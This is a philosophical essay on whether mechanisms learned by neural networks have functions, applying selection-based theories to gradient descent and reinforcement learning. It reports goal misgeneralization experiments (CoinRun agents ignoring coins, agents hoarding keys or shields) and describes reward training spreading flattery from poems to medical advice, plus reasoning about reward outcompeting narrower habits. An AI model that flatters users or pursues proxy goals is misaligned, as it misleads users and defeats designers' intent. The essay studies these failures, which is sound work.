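How much these differences matter depends on what the comparison is for. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, Simplicia points out that breeders can only work with traits a species already has, while engineers train language models from a blank slate and can supply as much feedback as they like. Her opponent, Doomimir, grants that the processes differ but denies that this affects his point that an optimizing process can produce minds that don't care about what it optimized for. They are arguing about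 how to predict goals. For functions, a difference matters only if it undermines one of the three jobs in Garson's parity argument, such as allowing for malfunction.

### Rocks on a beach

Rocks have been the main example in the debate over whether functions require reproduction. Soft rocks on a beach erode sooner than hard ones, so in time only the hard ones remain. If a feature had a function whenever it helped something outlast others, the function of a rock's hardness would be to withstand erosion, and a rock that wore away would have malfunctioned. Biologists don't say that rocks have functions, and Garson thinks a good definition should broadly agree with biologists about which things do.

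Garson first answered that the rocks aren't a population, because how fast one erodes makes no difference to the others. Neander, one of his critics, then imagined the rocks in a pile, where the waves knock them together and the hard ones grind down the soft. Garson replied that members of a real population affect many of the others, not just their neighbors. So the philosopher Peter Schulte imagined rocks tumbling down a mountain, and Brandon Conley imagined them in a machine that shakes them, where any rock can hit any other.

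In 2024 Garson accepted that the definition of a population needed to change. Under the new definition, a population is a group of individuals of the same type that affect one another's chances of persisting, surviving or reproducing because each one's use of a shared resource affects the others' ability to use it. Two mice running for the same food pellet meet this condition. Rocks in a shaker don't meet it because, although they damage each other, no rock uses up anything another rock needs. The effect can also be helpful, as when animals work together to keep another species away from their waterhole.

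Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, defends Millikan's requirement of reproduction. He was answering Garson's earlier definitions, but some of his objections carry over. One of Garson's examples is an octopus that attacks a crab and gets hurt. The pain suppresses the connection in its brain that led it to attack, and the connection that leads to retreat remains. Roloff asks which neurons belong to the population. Many other neurons, including those of rival octopuses, also affect how long these neurons last, and explaining one neuron's survival by what it did no longer seems informative in a population that large. The new requirement of a common resource makes the population smaller, though perhaps not small enough, since neurons all over a brain draw on the same blood supply.

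Roloff's other objection is that persistence explains less than reproduction. Reproduction can spread a trait through a population, whereas persistence can only explain why one individual outlasted some others. An individual that persists also keeps almost all its properties, so the process selects whole individuals instead of traits. He concludes that functions from persistence are a marginal case at best. He would say the octopus's neurons have derived functions, which come from the brain mechanism that strengthens them.

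In reply to critics like Conley, Garson points out that a theory requiring reproduction also admits odd cases. Clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, yet a crystal that fails to split in two isn't malfunctioning. Or suppose a machine happens to duplicate whichever ball bearings fall into its gaps, and smooth ones fall in more often. Soon most of the bearings are smooth, but their smoothness has no function. Garson seems right about this, so excluding rocks isn't enough to justify the reproduction requirement.

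Neither side was writing about networks, which don't fit their categories neatly. A rock survives or erodes as a whole, but gradient descent adjusts each weight according to that weight's own effect on the loss. It can change one mechanism and leave its neighbors mostly as they were, so Roloff's complaint about selecting whole individuals has less force here. Training may also meet the reproduction requirement. Roughly, Millikan counts B as a copy of A if B has certain features because A had them, and would have had different ones if A's had been different. The weights after a training step meet this condition because the program computes them from the weights before it. But training has no rival lines of descent. Millikan's definition requires a correlation between having some character and producing some effect, across a set that includes things without the character, and it isn't clear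 what else belongs in the set when there is only one network.

### Do weights or circuits compete?

One place to look for a population is inside the network, but the individual weights are a poor candidate. Training changes their values but doesn't add or remove any weights, so none outlasts another. Even a weight that falls to zero keeps its place in the network.

Circuits, which are groups of weights that carry out some computation together, do better. Under weight decay, as in Nanda and colleagues' adding network, a circuit lasts only if the gradient keeps rebuilding it, which happens only while the circuit is still needed to reduce the error. Once the rotation mechanism could handle the training pairs, there was little error left for the memorizing weights to correct, and they decayed. Both circuits depended on the same error and one of them used it up, which is competition of the kind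 Garson requires. But this competition depended on weight decay. Without it, there would have been no penalty for keeping the memorizing weights, and they might have stayed.

The parts of a single circuit, on the other hand, tend to survive or disappear together, because sines and cosines are useless to a network that never combines them. This makes it hard to say where one competitor ends and the next begins. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) starts from circuit Darwinism, the idea that circuits are the units of selection, but comes to think that it takes the most confusing part for granted. Its predictions depend heavily on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment. The essay proposes instead to look for the parts that training selects together and call those circuits.

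It also contrasts two pictures of where circuits come from, "prune" and "precipitate", and the difference matters for functions. In the first, a random network already contains many faint candidate circuits and training prunes most of them away, much as happened to the synapses in the kitten's visual cortex. In the second, a circuit forms where there was nothing like it before, as a crystal precipitates from a solution, so it may never have had a competitor.

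### Alternatives that never existed

Steering by the gradient looks like the largest difference between gradient descent and natural selection, but this difference almost disappears in a simple case. The network with a single weight *w*, which should turn an input of 2 into 6, starts at *w* = 1. Instead of calculating a slope, the engineers could test two copies with weights of 0.9 and 1.1, which have losses of 17.64 and 14.44. If they delete the worse copy, make two new variants of the better one, and repeat, the weight reaches 3 after 20 rounds.

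This is selection by almost any standard. The variants exist, they differ without regard to what would help, they compete for one place, and the engineers copy the winner because of what it does. Dividing the difference between the two losses, −3.2, by the difference between the two weights, 0.2, gives −16, which is the slope that gradient descent would calculate at *w* = 1 without making either copy. (The match is exact because the loss is a squared error. With other losses it would be very close for small enough variations.) So gradient descent responds to the same fact about the same alternatives, but without the alternatives ever existing.

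People who base functions on history accept that two identical things can have different functions because of their pasts, so they could distinguish a weight produced by gradient descent from an identical one selected from competing copies. But unlike Swampman, the weight produced by gradient descent has a past, in which its effect on the loss brought it near 3. That past also gives a standard by which the network malfunctions if someone later resets the weight to 1. Only the losing copies are missing, and it is hard to see what they would contribute to the function. A biologist could reasonably refuse to call the process selection, but that is a better reason to rename it than to deny that it creates functions. Training also differs partly from filing a key, because the person filing has a particular lock in mind and may know what shape is needed, whereas no one had to know the right weight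 for gradient descent to find it.

The gradient points toward lower loss, whatever anyone hoped the loss would measure, so the steering doesn't show that a mechanism's function comes from the engineers either. Lo and Zhao prove a related result about agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the best. If the standard of evaluation is wrong, generating more variants only gets them to the wrong behavior sooner.

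### Selection without a population

Arthur's *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* removes the need for a population altogether. Rudy Arthur, a computer scientist, holds that a system undergoes cumulative selection when it meets three conditions:

1. Its features vary randomly over time.
2. Some of its states persist longer than others.
3. How long its present state tends to persist is similar to how long its recent states did.

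Arthur illustrates this with a version of an example from Richard Dawkins. A combination lock has 23 wheels, each with the 26 letters of the alphabet, and it opens on METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second will need about 10²⁵ years to find the phrase. If each wheel instead stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes, even if the letters must be found one at a time in order. The correct letters accumulate because they stay in place, even though there is only one lock and it has no offspring.

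This approach excludes the rocks more neatly than a definition of populations does. Arthur sees a beach as a sieve. Erosion sorts the rocks already there, but nothing generates new variation for later sorting to build on, so the first condition fails however the rocks collide.

Arthur thinks that neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent meet all three conditions. The random choice of examples in each batch makes the weights vary. Weights far from the best values have steep gradients and change quickly, while weights near them change slowly and so persist. A small learning rate keeps each state similar to the last. One objection is that the gradient biases the variation. Arthur replies that counting biased searches as selection does little harm. Breeders bias variation too, and their animals still meet the usual conditions for evolution by selection, though we don't call the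 selection natural.

The reply is fair, but randomness seems to matter very little here. An engineer could compute the gradient from all the examples at every step, which would remove the randomness of the batches. The first condition would then fail, although the network might well develop the same mechanisms for the same reasons. It would be strange if those mechanisms had functions only when the batches were random.

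The second condition has a more serious problem, at least for anyone who wants to derive functions from it. Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature value that makes a state persist longer. States that persist usually have a low loss, but not always. Some common kinds of artificial neuron can get stuck at an output of zero for every training input. Small changes to the weights leading into such a neuron don't affect the loss, so the gradient for those weights is zero and training doesn't change them. They persist better than any useful weights in the network, even though they have no function.

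Cumulative selection also doesn't seem to be enough to give something a function. Arthur applies it to the sex ratio of a population and to the reflectivity of an imaginary planet whose white and black daisies keep its temperature near the one at which they grow best. Few people would say that a planet's reflectivity can malfunction. Arthur is trying to explain how complex arrangements arise without luck, and doesn't claim that everything cumulatively selected has a function. So if gradient descent meets the three conditions, training can build complicated things the way evolution can. Whether those things have functions depends on something further, presumably on whether they last because they lower the loss.

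### Selection among whole models

In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) treats lineages of models as the population. The paper applies evolution only to these lineages, and only under explicit assumptions about heredity, variation and selection among them. It also describes which distinctions a model must preserve to predict the next word as well as possible, but Dalla Riva says this is a theorem about the best possible predictor, not about where real training ends up.

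This suggests comparing a training run to the development of one organism, with selection occurring when developers keep some models, build new ones from them and drop the rest. This view would satisfy the strictest version of the selected-effects account, because there are many models, developers copy them, and the differences between training runs that start from different random weights don't depend on which run will turn out better. The flattery that brings customers back to a company's successive models would have a selection history much like that of zebra stripes.

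But selection of this kind is coarse. Developers choose among a handful of models by test scores and sales, so their choices can favor only effects that differ between those models and that a person or a test detects. If one maze model follows red and another follows doors, and both score perfectly in mazes with red doors, the choice between them favors neither mechanism. A mechanism in the first model of its line would have no function until developers had kept or copied the model because of it. Training builds nearly all the mechanisms, so an account that leaves out training fails to explain most of them.

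Calling training "development" would also do little to settle whether it counts as selection, because development can include selection. On Garson's view, selection among synapses is part of how a kitten's visual cortex develops, and behavior can develop through selection too. In one of his examples, an infant finds that an especially piercing cry brings its father, and so cries that way more often.

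### Behaviors that compete for attempts

Reinforcement learning works a lot like the infant's crying, and in a simple version of it the mathematics of learning and of evolution coincide. Suppose a model faces the same situation repeatedly and has a fixed list of possible behaviors. Its policy, which is the rule for how often it does each one, is a softmax. Every behavior *i* has an adjustable preference θᵢ, and the model chooses that behavior with probability

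*p*ᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

Let *r*ᵢ be the reward for behavior *i*, and let *m* = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*r*ⱼ be the mean reward. A small increase in θᵢ changes the mean reward at the rate *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *m*). The ordinary policy gradient changes each preference in proportion to this rate. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, rather than the preferences. This cancels the factor *p*ᵢ, so each preference changes at the rate *r*ᵢ − *m*.

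To get from preferences to shares, note that under a softmax a behavior's share grows at a rate equal to the share times the amount by which its preference is rising faster than the average preference. The average here weights each behavior by its share, and the weighted average of *r*ⱼ − *m* is zero. So

rate of change of *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *m*)

This is the replicator equation. Evolutionary theorists use it for types of organism, where *p*ᵢ is a type's share of the population and *r*ᵢ is its fitness. If two behaviors have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and earn rewards of 0.5 and 1.0, the mean reward is 0.55. The rarer behavior's share grows at a rate of 0.1 × (1.0 − 0.55) = 0.045, and the common one's share shrinks at the same rate. Arthur's formula for long beaks spreading among finches, *sp*(1 − *p*), also gives 0.045 for an advantage *s* of 0.5 and a share *p* of 0.1.

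Evolution resembles gradient descent in some ways, and reinforcement learning resembles evolution in others. Stillwell (2026), in *A finite-population bound on the selection limit*, cites a result by Akin and Shahshahani that selection on the shares of a population follows the gradient of mean fitness, if distance is measured as it is for the natural gradient. The population as a whole therefore follows a gradient even though individual mutations are undirected. In reinforcement learning, a model has to try a behavior before it can be rewarded for it, so trying behaviors plays the part of mutation. Directed changes therefore distinguish training from evolution less in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, where the label is available from the start.

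The match with the replicator equation is exact only for the natural gradient, which programs that train large models rarely compute in full. With the ordinary gradient and the same learning rate, the rarer behavior in the example would grow at 0.0081 instead of 0.045. With three behaviors, the best one can shrink. Suppose their shares are 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 and their rewards are 0.8, 0 and 1. The best behavior grows at about 0.02 under the replicator equation, but under the ordinary gradient it shrinks at first, at about 0.002, because the most common behavior is nearly as good and gains much faster. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores rich-get-richer effects and how much the outcome depends on where the model starts. Training can still count as selection despite such effects, since evolution also depends on its starting point, but a behavior that spreads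 hasn't always earned the most reward.

The replicator equation doesn't settle whether the behaviors compete in Garson's sense. The biologist Richard Lewontin described two strains of bacteria that multiply at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other. Their shares can also obey the equation, simply because shares have to add up to one, yet the strains aren't a population on Garson's definition. But behaviors in reinforcement learning do share a limited resource, the model's attempts. A behavior can earn reward only when the model tries it, and an attempt that goes to one behavior isn't available to another. When the common behavior takes nine attempts in ten, only one is left for the better behavior. So the behaviors of a simple policy meet Garson's condition, and the ones that training strengthens can have functions on his account.

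Chance matters more than the equation suggests. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi note that analyses using replicator dynamics often average out the randomness of exploration, the environment and the updates. The average shows the general trend, but individual runs can depart from it. If a behavior has a share of one in a thousand, a model has about a 90 percent chance of never trying it in a hundred attempts. Similarly, beneficial mutations often disappear by chance before selection can spread them.

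Real networks complicate this further because their behaviors depend on shared weights instead of each having its own preference, so rewarding one behavior changes others. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026), an online post, describes a framework in which rewarding a behavior strengthens the motivation behind it at the expense of other motivations in that context, and the strengthened motivation carries over to similar contexts. For example, if raters reward a model for flattering people about their poems, it might begin to flatter them about their medical decisions too. The medical flattery would have spread without any reward for it, so on Garson's definition it would have no function of its own yet, though the mechanism behind both kinds of flattery may have the function of flattering people about their poems.

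Sharing also favors some strategies over others. The toy model in *Physics of RL* compares behaviors that each earn high reward in one kind of task with reasoning about how to get reward, which can work in every kind. The more varied the tasks, the more likely this reasoning is to outcompete the narrower behaviors, even if it was very improbable at first. This is a little like a gene that is useful in every habitat competing with many genes that are each useful in one.

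In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research develop a general framework for studying why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. Their method, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies those pressures, and they confirmed it in experiments with different models and training setups. They offer these measurements as a shared way to test the mostly qualitative arguments people now make about why traits spread.

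This matters for functions because a trait can become more common without selection favoring it. It may have come along with something else, as the medical flattery did. To say that training selected a trait for an effect, we need to know how much of the trait's spread was due to that effect, and measuring the separate pressures helps us find out. Even with that measure, traits aren't separate individuals like mice, because two traits that share most of their weights may interfere with each other in one task and reinforce each other in the next.

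### What training never selected

Even if training is a kind of selection, a trained network contains plenty that training never selected. Networks start with random weights, and some of these, such as the weights of stuck neurons, may stay close to their starting values because changing them would have made no difference. A random starting value can still acquire a function, as a chance mutation can, if it happens to help and training keeps it for that reason.

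Training also changes weights in ways that don't reduce the loss overall. Each batch is a random sample, so a step may suit the examples in that batch and slightly hurt others, and over many steps these effects roughly cancel out. A weight can still change a lot this way. The closest parallel in biology is genetic drift, in which a trait spreads by luck. Arthur excludes drift from cumulative selection because the variants don't differ in their chances of persisting.

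A model's distinctions can also be useless for prediction. Dalla Riva shows that treating two states of the world as the same raises a model's loss only if the training text would continue differently in the two cases. Suppose two languages are equally common, and at some point one always continues with one word and the other with another. A model that doesn't distinguish the languages has an extra loss of ln 2, about 0.69, at that point. If the two never differ anywhere in the training text, treating them as the same adds no loss. A model might still distinguish them, but not because doing so helped it predict that text.

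Ablation can help find these leftovers, but not reliably. If removing part of a finished network leaves the training loss unchanged, training probably wasn't maintaining that part for any function at the end. But another mechanism may be compensating for the missing one, or the part may have mattered earlier and become redundant, as the memorizing weights did in the adding network. Engineers who saved copies of the network throughout training can check for the second possibility by removing the part from each copy and seeing whether the loss ever rises.

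## What was a learned mechanism selected for?

Suppose an engineer removes the red-responding mechanism from every saved copy of the maze model, and each time the model earns less reward. Then the mechanism isn't a leftover. If training is a kind of selection, training kept the mechanism because of something it did. But in every training maze, the mechanism responded to red, turned the model toward red objects, and brought the model to doors. On the selected-effects account, the mechanism's function depends on which of these effects training selected it for.

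### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced a distinction for such cases, between selection *of* and selection *for*, in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*. He illustrates it with a toy, a closed tube containing balls of several sizes. Shelves divide the tube into levels, and the holes in the shelves get smaller from top to bottom. If a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. They are also the only green ones. Shaking the toy therefore results in selection *of* green balls, but the selection is *for* small size, because a small red ball would also have fallen through and a large green one would have got stuck.

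Only selection *for* an effect gives a part its function, which is why hearts are for pumping and not for being red. A network can also have features that, like the heart's redness, weren't selected for. The unused sixth frequency in Nanda and colleagues' adding network may be one, since training probably produced it for some reason other than its usefulness in addition.

The maze model's mechanism, by contrast, earned the reward partly by responding to red, because the model wouldn't have reached the doors if the mechanism had responded to some other color. Turning the model and getting it to the door also helped earn the reward. Sober's distinction excludes things that merely accompany success, but it leaves all three of these steps, since each contributed to success.

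### The frog and the fly

Philosophers illustrate this difficulty with frogs. A frog shoots out its tongue when a small dark thing, usually a fly, moves across its visual field. Some state in the frog's brain connects the sight to the snap, and Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, lists three things it might represent: a small dark moving thing, a fly, or frog food. The state doesn't represent pellets from a BB gun, even though a frog will snap at one, because snapping at pellets never helped a frog. But all three candidates help explain why the frog's ancestors did well. They caught flies by detecting small dark things, and got food by catching flies.

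This is the indeterminacy problem, and it affects what counts as a mistake. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error if the state represents food, but not if the state represents small dark moving things.

Millikan's answer starts from how an animal uses the state. The frog's visual system produces it and the tongue mechanism consumes it. The state represents whatever had to be true of the world for the consumer to do its job in the way that kept such mechanisms in existence. There had to be food, so the state represents food. Neander objects that this makes the content too specific. An infected fly wouldn't have helped the frog, and neither would a fly with a hungry crow beside it, so on Millikan's account the state should represent healthy food with no crow nearby. Millikan replies that the visual system can't have the function of signaling such conditions, because nothing that reaches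 the frog's eye indicates them. Critics doubt that this reply excludes the crow without also excluding food.

Neander's own answer is that the state represents something small, dark and moving, because those are the features frogs' eyes are sensitive to. Selection can favor a sensitivity only if some ancestor had it, and no frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutritional value. Error is still possible on this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. Neander also has to explain why the state doesn't represent something still closer to the eye, such as a pattern of light on the retina. She says that selection favored responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way around. Whether this is consistent with the rest of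 her theory is also in dispute.

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, looks for an answer between these two. A part's "specific function" is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have, at the level of analysis where it appears as a single component. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. If oxygen isn't circulating, the heart may be working properly and the lungs may be at fault. On this view the frog's tongue mechanism is for catching flying insects, so the state represents a flying insect. Bergman asks why it isn't for catching *non-poisonous* insects, since nothing else in the frog has the job of avoiding poisonous ones.

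The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a case that is even closer to the maze. Creatures called kimu are color-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. The mutants enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise. This keeps them out of the valley while predators called snorf are hunting there, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. The state represents the absence of snorf on Millikan's theory and red on Neander's. Pietroski points out that these kimu would eagerly approach a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

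The maze model that heads for a red box is like those kimu. Knowing that the kimu respond to red helps us predict where they will go much more than knowing that the response once kept them safe, but to explain why there are so many of them, we have to mention the snorf. Both facts are part of the history, and I see no reason in the idea of selection itself to count only one.

*How Frogs See the World* proposes settling the matter by testing which interpretation fits the best scientific explanations of animal behavior. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that existing solutions fail and proposes one based on explanation. Bergman thinks there may be nothing to settle. Theorists disagree about which interpretation a good theory should give, as well as which theory gives it, and Bergman takes this as a sign that the frog's state has no single determinate content. Bergman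 compares the state to a vague word like "bald", which is meaningful even though there may be no fact about exactly how many hairs a bald man can have.

### Can selection distinguish things that always go together?

Jerry Fodor used the frog to argue that selection can't give states determinate contents. Suppose that all the small dark moving things where frogs live are flies. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small dark moving things will then eat the same meals and leave the same number of offspring. Natural selection depends only on such results, so it can't have favored one of these frogs over the other. In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini extended the argument to natural selection in general. If two traits always occur together, a breeder can still select for one of them because she has it in mind, but natural selection can't, because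 no mind guides it.

Sober and others replied that selection for a trait depends on what the trait causes, and that two traits can differ in what they cause even if they always occur together. In the toy, the green balls were exactly the small ones. They still got through the holes because of their size, not their color, and this was true whether or not anyone had size in mind.

I think this answers Fodor's general argument, but it doesn't settle the case of the frog. A fly triggered the frog's tongue because it was small and dark, and eating it was worthwhile because it was nutritious. Fodor saw no causes that could settle what the frog's state represents, but here there are two, at different stages of the same process, and Millikan and Neander disagree about which stage determines it.

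The stages are easier to separate in training than in evolution, because engineers can read the program that computes the reward. In the maze, that program checked only whether the model had reached a door. If one of the doors had been blue and the model had reached it anyway, it would have earned the same reward. But the model relied on redness to reach the door, so steering toward red was one of the ways it earned reward. The redness of the place where it ended up earned nothing, like the green of the balls.

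### Two cues for one answer

This still doesn't explain why a model comes to rely on one cue when another would have worked just as well. A very small model shows how that can happen. It receives two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The correct answer *y* always equals *x*₁, but throughout training, *x*₂ happens to be three times *x*₁.

Take an example where *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3, so that the correct answer is 1. With squared error, the loss is

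(*w*₁ + 3*w*₂ − 1)²

This is zero whenever *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ = 1. The model could rely entirely on *x*₁, with weights of 1 and 0, or ignore it, with weights of 0 and ⅓. Infinitely many combinations in between also satisfy the equation, and the loss is the same for all of them.

Gradient descent nevertheless ends at one particular combination. It changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input. Since *x*₂ is three times *x*₁, *w*₂ changes three times as fast as *w*₁. If both weights start at zero, *w*₂ is therefore always three times *w*₁, and the only such combination with zero loss is *w*₁ = 0.1 and *w*₂ = 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step takes the weights to 0.02 and 0.06 and the output from 0 to 0.2. Each later step removes a fifth of the remaining error.

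Now suppose someone separates the cues. When *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, the output is only 0.1, though the correct answer is 1. When *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 3, the output is 0.9, though the correct answer is 0. The model learned to rely mainly on the cue that was irrelevant to the engineers, and nothing in the loss favored that cue.

The final weights depended on the learning rule and on two things unrelated to the task, the scale of the inputs and the starting weights. If the engineers had measured *x*₂ in units nine times as large, making it a third of *x*₁, training would have ended with weights of 0.9 and 0.3, and the model would have relied mainly on *x*₁. If they had kept the original units but started *w*₁ at 0.9 and *w*₂ at 0, training would have ended at 0.91 and 0.03.

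Training kept *w*₂ at 0.3 because that brought the output closer to the right answer, which it did by passing on *x*₂. We can say that training selected *w*₂ for improving the output or for passing on *x*₂, and both descriptions are true, as they were in the frog's case. But *w*₂ grew larger than *w*₁ only because its input was larger. In Sober's terms, there was selection for a strong signal and selection of *x*₂.

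A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. A mechanism can have a function even if this bias helped produce it. Biological traits have functions even though natural selection works only with the variants that arise. No frog, for example, was ever born that could detect nutrients from a distance. Inductive bias helps explain why training produced a particular mechanism, but training kept the mechanism because it lowered the loss.

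A few examples that separate the cues can eventually change the outcome, but they do so slowly. Suppose that in 2 percent of the training examples *x*₁ is 1, *x*₂ is 0 and the correct answer is still 1. Then only a weight of 1 on *x*₁ and 0 on *x*₂ gives zero loss on every example. If each step uses the average gradient over all the examples, the error on the ordinary examples still halves about every three steps. But the model's reliance on the wrong cue, *x*₂, takes about 1,900 steps to halve. By then its response to *x*₁ alone has risen from 0.1 to 0.55.

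### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem in deep reinforcement learning. Its best-known case uses a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. In training, however, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level.

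The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of the levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher percentages reduced it further. Even the agent that had never seen a misplaced coin wasn't completely indifferent to coins, since it missed them somewhat less often than an agent would if they were invisible. Similarly, the small model kept a weight of 0.1 on *x*₁, so the cue the engineers cared about still had a little influence.

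A further experiment shows that one training run produced two components with different substitutes for the coin, so it is only partly right to say that the agent had learned to reach the end wall. The components were an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall, so an agent guided by it would have stayed there. The actor instead kept running to the right, through the wall, all 114 times it got that far.

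Two other experiments used mazes. In one, the agent was a mouse trained with cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was moved elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. It did this to some extent even when the cheese had varied in training within a region around the corner, unless that region was quite large. In the other experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze. When it then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it preferred the target's color to its shape. This is very similar to the red door case that Hubinger and colleagues had imagined three years earlier.

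In these examples the substitute fitted the training reward perfectly or nearly so, but it doesn't always need to fit that closely. In another game, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in a corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

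In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They define a model as misgeneralizing its goal if, in a new setting, it can still do what its designers wanted but behaves as though it had a different goal. The model needn't represent a goal internally. In one of their examples, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the correct order, which it could learn in training by following an expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following, even though it could observe the penalty it received each time.

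They also trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could pick up shields, which earned no reward but protected it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so shields were nearly always worth having. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem. The short episodes did contain evidence that only apples earned reward, but an agent that preferred shields still scored well in them.

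Langosco and colleagues expect training to favor substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal, or that turn up more often than the reward does. Keys are an example, since the agent found them more often than it opened chests. Varied training makes some substitutes fail, but it can't make all of them fail. Putting the coin in random places separates reaching the coin from reaching the wall, but getting the coin still coincides with getting the reward. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the variety of tasks itself favors reasoning about reward over narrower habits.

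### Did the agent malfunction?

If we extend Millikan's answer about the frog to CoinRun, the mechanism that moves the agent to the right is for getting coins, because coins earned the reward that kept the mechanism in place. When the coin is somewhere else, the mechanism fails to do what it is for, though nothing in it has broken. If we extend Neander's answer, the mechanism's function depends on what it became sensitive to, which was mostly the layout of the level. It is then doing what training selected it to do, though nobody intended that function. Papineau's answer depends on how we divide up the agent. If another component had the function of finding coins, this mechanism's specific function would be to move the agent right, and missing the coin wouldn't count as its failure. But there may be no such component, just as the frog has nothing to protect it from poisonous insects. On Bergman's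 view, there may be no fact about which of these descriptions is correct.

We have to choose among these answers only if the mechanism must have a single function, which is an odd requirement. The heart circulates oxygen by pumping blood. If the lungs fail, it still pumps blood but no longer circulates oxygen, and nobody concludes that there is no fact about what hearts are for. The CoinRun agent's case seems similar. Training selected the mechanism for running right because running right led to coins, so its functions are both to run right and to get coins. When the coin is moved, the mechanism still makes the agent run right but fails to get the coin.

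The training history gives less support to a third candidate, reaching the end of the level. Arriving there accompanied the reward but didn't produce it, since the end itself was worth no points and the agent would have earned just as much for a coin anywhere else. So the agent did acquire an unintended function, but that function was an unintended way of getting coins. Showing that the agent had come to value some other destination for its own sake would require a further argument about its goals.

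A mechanism can have several functions at once, but an internal state that represents something can't be both true and false when a pellet flies past, so the frog has caused more trouble for teleosemantics than for theories of function. Dretske suggested in 1986 that a state has a determinate content only in a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, because then no fixed list of cues could be what the state represents. The CoinRun agent's weights didn't change after training, so it couldn't learn to recognize misplaced coins and wouldn't meet this condition.

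The accounts of function disagree about this agent much as they did about the maze model. For the intentionalist, and for Dong and Piccinini, the agent is a defective coin-collector. For Boorse, its mechanism is working properly if the agent corrects its course toward the right-hand end after every obstacle. On the causal-role account, the mechanism has changed its role without malfunctioning, and on the organizational account it has no function within the agent. On Dennett's view, no further fact would settle whether the mechanism has malfunctioned.

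All of these verdicts are compatible with everything the agent did, so the experiments can't show which is correct. They do rule out a simple breakdown, because a broken agent wouldn't have handled the obstacles so well.

### Words, beliefs and the world

Philosophers are having a similar dispute about language models. A model trained on a lot of text about rain has internal states that vary with what a text says about rain. Philosophers disagree about whether those states are about rain or only about the word "rain" and the words that appear near it.

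Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some states of language models can be about the world. They require that the state carry information about something in the world and that training selected it for carrying that information. They think the first requirement is easy to meet, because the people who wrote the training text had experience of the world and a model can learn from them indirectly, as most of us learned about enriched uranium. The second is harder to meet, because the model's immediate task is only to predict the next word. But they distinguish this proximate function from the ultimate functions that a model may perform by predicting words, such as describing things accurately.

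Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns the training that comes after next-word prediction. Human raters compare a model's answers, partly for factual accuracy, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. If a state helps the model give accurate answers, this training keeps it because of the information it carries about the facts. *Are language models rational?* (2024) uses a similar argument to conclude that such states can become beliefs, since being true is now part of their function. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't go this far, and they leave open whether models understand anything.

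*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, uses the same kind of theory to reach a different conclusion. It argues that the states of a model trained only to predict text represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later training redirects those states toward human beliefs, as expressed in texts and ratings. It adds that a model might not need states about the world to understand things.

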